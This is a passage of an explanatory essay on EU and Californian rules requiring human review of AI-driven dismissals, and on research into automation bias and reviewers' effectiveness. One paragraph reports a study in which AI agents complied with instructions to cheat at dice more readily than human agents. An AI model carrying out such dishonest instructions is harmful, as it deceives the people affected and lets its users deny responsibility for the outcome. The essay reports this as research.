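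The court put the burden of proof on the company, which had the records, and considered what the reviewers had done rather than their job titles. At the warehouse, a personnel officer who confirmed the packer's dismissal from a dashboard would probably fail the same test. An officer who phoned her first and could explain why her answer didn't change the outcome would probably pass, even if he was wrong and felt nothing for her.

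### The Platform Work Directive

The EU went further for people who get their work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to overrule the software, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons and can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The rules on software also cover self-employed riders and drivers.

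Some of the Directive's other duties apply before anyone faces dismissal. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them (Human Rights Watch, *EU*, 2026). Platforms also may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024).

This addresses the problem in the Uber case much better than Article 22 does, because it deals directly with the reviewers' competence and authority. But it guarantees a conversation only after the decision. A driver with no income has to wait up to two weeks for a reply, and the person who replies may be reluctant to admit that a colleague was wrong.

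Most workers also can't use these rights yet. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same findings. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a rider in Germany generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until Germany has passed a law, so for now she has to rely on the GDPR.

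Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is not surprised by the delays in countries that are holding elections. She worries more that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, and Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes her warning about a "Trojan horse" in the Czech Republic.

### The AI Act

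A packer with an ordinary warehouse job doesn't work through a platform, so the Directive wouldn't help her even in Italy, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 probably would. It classes AI used to recruit, promote, dismiss, monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk. Anyone who sells such a system must design it so that people can oversee it, including the ability to disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell workers that the system is in use.

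The Act also requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But a supervisor with 40 flags to clear in a morning may know about this tendency and still approve them without enough checking.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They require a person to oversee the software, but not to make the decision. An employer that also complied with the GDPR could let the software recommend every dismissal while a trained supervisor watched for mistakes.

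### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as the first of its kind in the United States.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's text, which covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion. A language model that recommends dismissing the packer clearly qualifies. The warehouse's four-week rule may not qualify if the software only compares her average with the target, because the definition excludes calculators and databases.

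An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

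The law doesn't define "primarily". Suppose the packer's manager sees the flag, gives her a bad appraisal, and dismisses her because of it. He could say he relied mainly on his own judgement, though he might never have written the appraisal without the flag. In the Meta lawsuit, too, the company says that people made the decisions. In California, at least, once someone has shown that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

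Corroboration is the law's weakest point. The reviewer may use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that someone "will need to" review these materials, but the law lists them only as examples of supporting information. Read literally, the law would let a reviewer confirm the packer's dismissal after checking only that she averaged 70 parcels an hour, which she did. He would have no duty to ask about her circumstances, though he could call the output incomplete if he happened to learn of her husband's death.

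In June 2026 the bill still required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), but the final version does not. The final version also lets the employer send the notice at the same time as the dismissal, so the packer's first chance to speak to a person about the flag may be when she calls the number on the letter.

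SB 947 is also much narrower than SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review. It would have required employers to tell workers about most systems before using them. An early draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, also gave workers 30 days to appeal to a human reviewer, who had to evaluate all the evidence objectively.

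In his veto message, Newsom agreed that such systems can harm workers but objected to notice requirements that would cover "even the most innocuous tools". Business groups made similar complaints about SB 947 and said compliance costs would discourage tools that could reduce bias. Their concern has some merit, given how badly managers did when they overruled the hiring test. But SB 947 doesn't stop employers from using such tools, and the penalty is only $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders and damages, but the packer can't sue under the law herself.

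### Rules against reading emotions

A machine that worked out how the packer felt would have some cognitive empathy, but several of these laws restrict such inferences. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Platform Work Directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, according to Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*.

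California's AB 1883, which applies from January 2027, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state. A legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes such practices as invasive and "scientifically questionable". The doubt about the science is fair when the software reads faces, which are a poor guide to what people feel. But the ban would make sense even if the software were accurate, because a packer may not want her employer to know that she cried before her shift. She has more reason to object if the software can detect this correctly.

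The AI Act and California's law treat written messages differently. The packer might write to an AI manager that she can't face the drive past the hospital, and the model might infer that she is grieving. The European Commission reads the AI Act's ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so this inference would fall outside it. California's definition of a surveillance tool, in the text that CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, covers systems that collect employees' communications, so the employer might have broken California's law by using the model.

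If a worker wrote that her husband had died, the model wouldn't have to infer the death. But it could hardly predict how long her work would suffer without assuming something about how she felt. Courts will probably have to decide whether an ordinary response to a message counts as inferring emotion. A cautious employer might set its software to ignore anything a worker says about her feelings, which would protect her privacy but make the software's recommendation worse. That would make it even more important for a person to read the message.

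### Whether the law can require empathy

When SB 7 was before the legislature, Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that "bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The law she eventually got requires a person but doesn't specify what that person should be like. The European rules require competence, training and authority but not empathy, so a reviewer with no concern for the packer could satisfy them.

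Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the rules neglect the quality of the people who intervene, and proposes criteria for their moral character as well as their knowledge. Such criteria would come closest to requiring empathy, but it is hard to see how a regulator would test for moral character. Psychopathic offenders and language models can both give acceptable answers to moral questions, so a written test would mostly show that a reviewer knew what to say.

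The rules protect more ordinary things. Article 22 lets people contest decisions that no person made, the Platform Work Directive adds a right to reasons and to a reviewer with authority over the decision, SB 947 guards against acting on output that a person can't support, and the bans on emotion inference protect privacy. A law could also require an employer to meet a worker before dismissing her. That wouldn't make anyone care about her, but a manager capable of concern is more likely to feel it when meeting her than when looking at a spreadsheet.

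### What people do with a machine's advice

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the software, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and often make final decisions that are less accurate than the algorithm's.

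Green also thinks that these policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe. A warehouse could answer criticism of its scoring system by saying that a manager reviews every flag, and nobody would ask whether the score was any good. He would instead make an agency show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that its oversight works, and then let the public review its case. His evidence is about governments, and a private employer has no voters to satisfy, but it could still have to show a regulator or a union that its reviewers catch mistakes.

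An experiment at the University of Washington shows how readily people can follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. The main candidates were equally qualified men of different races. Participants given no AI advice, or advice that favoured no group, chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, and followed the most biased recommendations in about 90% of cases.

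The participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody's career depended on their choices. Since the candidates were equally good, the AI's preference may also have served as a tie-breaker, and people might resist obviously bad advice more. But a biased system could escape notice at work in the same way, because each choice looks reasonable by itself and a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't see the pattern. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations chose somewhat more fairly, so preparation may help a little.

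The hiring managers whom Hoffman and colleagues studied seem to have made the opposite mistake of overruling advice they should have followed. Both findings can be true, because people can follow a machine too readily when it is wrong and still overrule it when it is right. How often a reviewer disagrees with the software is therefore a poor measure of how well he reviews.

Regulators have noticed the problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists common assumptions about human oversight, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and that people and machines work better together. According to DLA Piper, a person may be "in the loop" under a written policy but in practice have little time, information or authority, with the machine's recommendation treated as the default.

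### Giving the order and taking the blame

Reviewers come in at the end of the process, after someone else has chosen the target, the four-week trigger and what the software should aim for. Delegation may change how that person behaves too.

Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). In the main task, participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three-quarters were when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Fewer than one in six were honest when they could instead set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Apparently many people who wouldn't lie themselves, or explicitly instruct a machine to lie, were willing to ask for more profit and leave the method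 to the machine.

Other participants acted as human agents, and they were more likely than the AI systems to refuse instructions to cheat outright.

The studies looked at cheating at dice for small sums, which is very different from running a warehouse, and none involved dismissals. Still, a director who would never order anyone to dismiss a bereaved worker might tell a system to cut the cost of low output by 10%. If the system then flags the packer, the director hasn't chosen her, and the reviewer can say he only confirmed the figures. Requiring a person to approve each flag doesn't change the director's instruction, so a company would also need to record who set the goal and hold that person responsible for the resulting dismissals.

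In practice, the blame may fall on the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice.

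A reviewer at the warehouse could end up in the same position. He has five minutes per file and a manager who complains when he overturns too many flags. Then a newspaper reports that the company has dismissed a widow, and the company announces that the reviewer failed to follow its procedures. The public now has someone to hold responsible, but he is the wrong person, or at least not the only one. Responsibility is a good reason to have a person decide only if that person has enough control to decide differently.

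### A thousand flags

Suppose software at a chain of warehouses flags 1,000 workers for dismissal in a year, and 100 of the flags are wrong, meaning that a fair manager who knew all the facts would keep the worker on. A reviewer looks at every file and overturns 20% of the wrong flags and, for simplicity, none of the right ones.

That leaves 80 wrongful dismissals out of 980. His review lowers the share of dismissals that are wrongful from 10% to about 8%, yet the company could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every one.

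Even a careful, unbiased reviewer can miss wrong flags if he lacks the information to recognize them. Suppose that of 100 wrong flags, 20 come from errors in the output figures, such as a scanner that stopped counting. Another 30 have an explanation somewhere in the personnel file, and only the worker can explain the other 50. A perfect reviewer who sees only the figures could catch at most 20. The table shows what would happen if a reviewer made no mistakes with the information he had.

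| What the reviewer does | Wrong flags overturned | Wrongful dismissals left |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the output figures | 20 | 80 |
| Also reads the personnel file | 50 | 50 |
| Also hears the worker | 100 | 0 |
| Hears every worker, but head office rejects half of his reversals | 50 | 50 |
| Has time to hear only a quarter of the workers, and checks the figures for the rest | 40 | 60 |

The top row would satisfy a literal reading of California's corroboration rule. The packer's case belongs in one of the lower rows, because nobody wrote down that her husband had died. Telling the reviewer to try harder, or training him about automation bias, would not help her if he still saw only the figures.

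Real reviewers make mistakes at every stage, so no company would get down to zero. Some workers will also lie, and a reviewer who hears a convincing story may keep someone the company could fairly dismiss. But the example shows why independent evidence matters. Checking the data that produced the flag can show only whether the software calculated correctly, and in 80 of the 100 wrong cases it did.

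### Making the review real

Authority is probably the easiest thing to give a reviewer. The person who hears the packer should be able to stop the dismissal without asking head office, and his own appraisal shouldn't depend on how many flags he confirms. The Platform Work Directive's protection for reviewers could be useful in any workplace.

Giving reviewers enough time is more expensive. Reviewing 1,000 files for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, while a 45-minute conversation with every worker takes 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work. Business groups are right that real review is expensive, but the company would spend less than an hour on each possible dismissal, which isn't much when someone may lose her income. It could also reduce the number of flags by first asking everyone whose output drops, in a short message, whether anything has happened.

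It matters that the worker speaks before the decision, because once the company has sent the letter and stopped her pay, a reviewer has to undo something other people have already defended. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential before the output takes effect. If possible, the reviewer should also hear her account and write down a provisional view before he sees the software's recommendation, so that it doesn't shape his questions.

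A language model could help with the conversation without making the decision. It could search the file for reasons to keep the worker on as well as reasons to dismiss her, and list questions for the reviewer to ask. Since people tend to follow a machine's suggestions, a model that pointed to the sentence about the hospice on page nine might do some good. But several models missed relevant facts in messy accounts, and a reviewer who read only the model's summary would miss whatever it left out.

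The employer should also check whether its reviewers catch mistakes. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) suggests tracking how many errors reviewers detect and how often they overrule the system. The second figure can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each overturn 50 of the 1,000 flags, a rate of 5%. If the first overturns only wrong flags, 50 wrongful dismissals remain. If the second chooses at random, only about five of the overturned flags are wrong, and about 95 wrongful dismissals remain.

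To tell them apart, the company needs cases where it already knows the answer. It could mix invented files, like those for testing a language model, with the real ones and count how many wrong flags each reviewer catches. For cases that only the worker can explain, it would need people to play the workers in practice interviews. It should repeat the exercise when the software changes because, according to the checklist, an update can make reviewers' training obsolete.

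A reviewer who meets only the packer at a hearing may favour her, as participants favoured Sheri Summers, and forget the colleagues doing her share of the work. Workers also differ in how well they tell their story, and some can't bear to tell it, so the packer should be able to bring a colleague or union representative. Before he decides, the reviewer should look at how the company treated the packer it dismissed last year. If nobody asked that man what had happened, someone should ring him.
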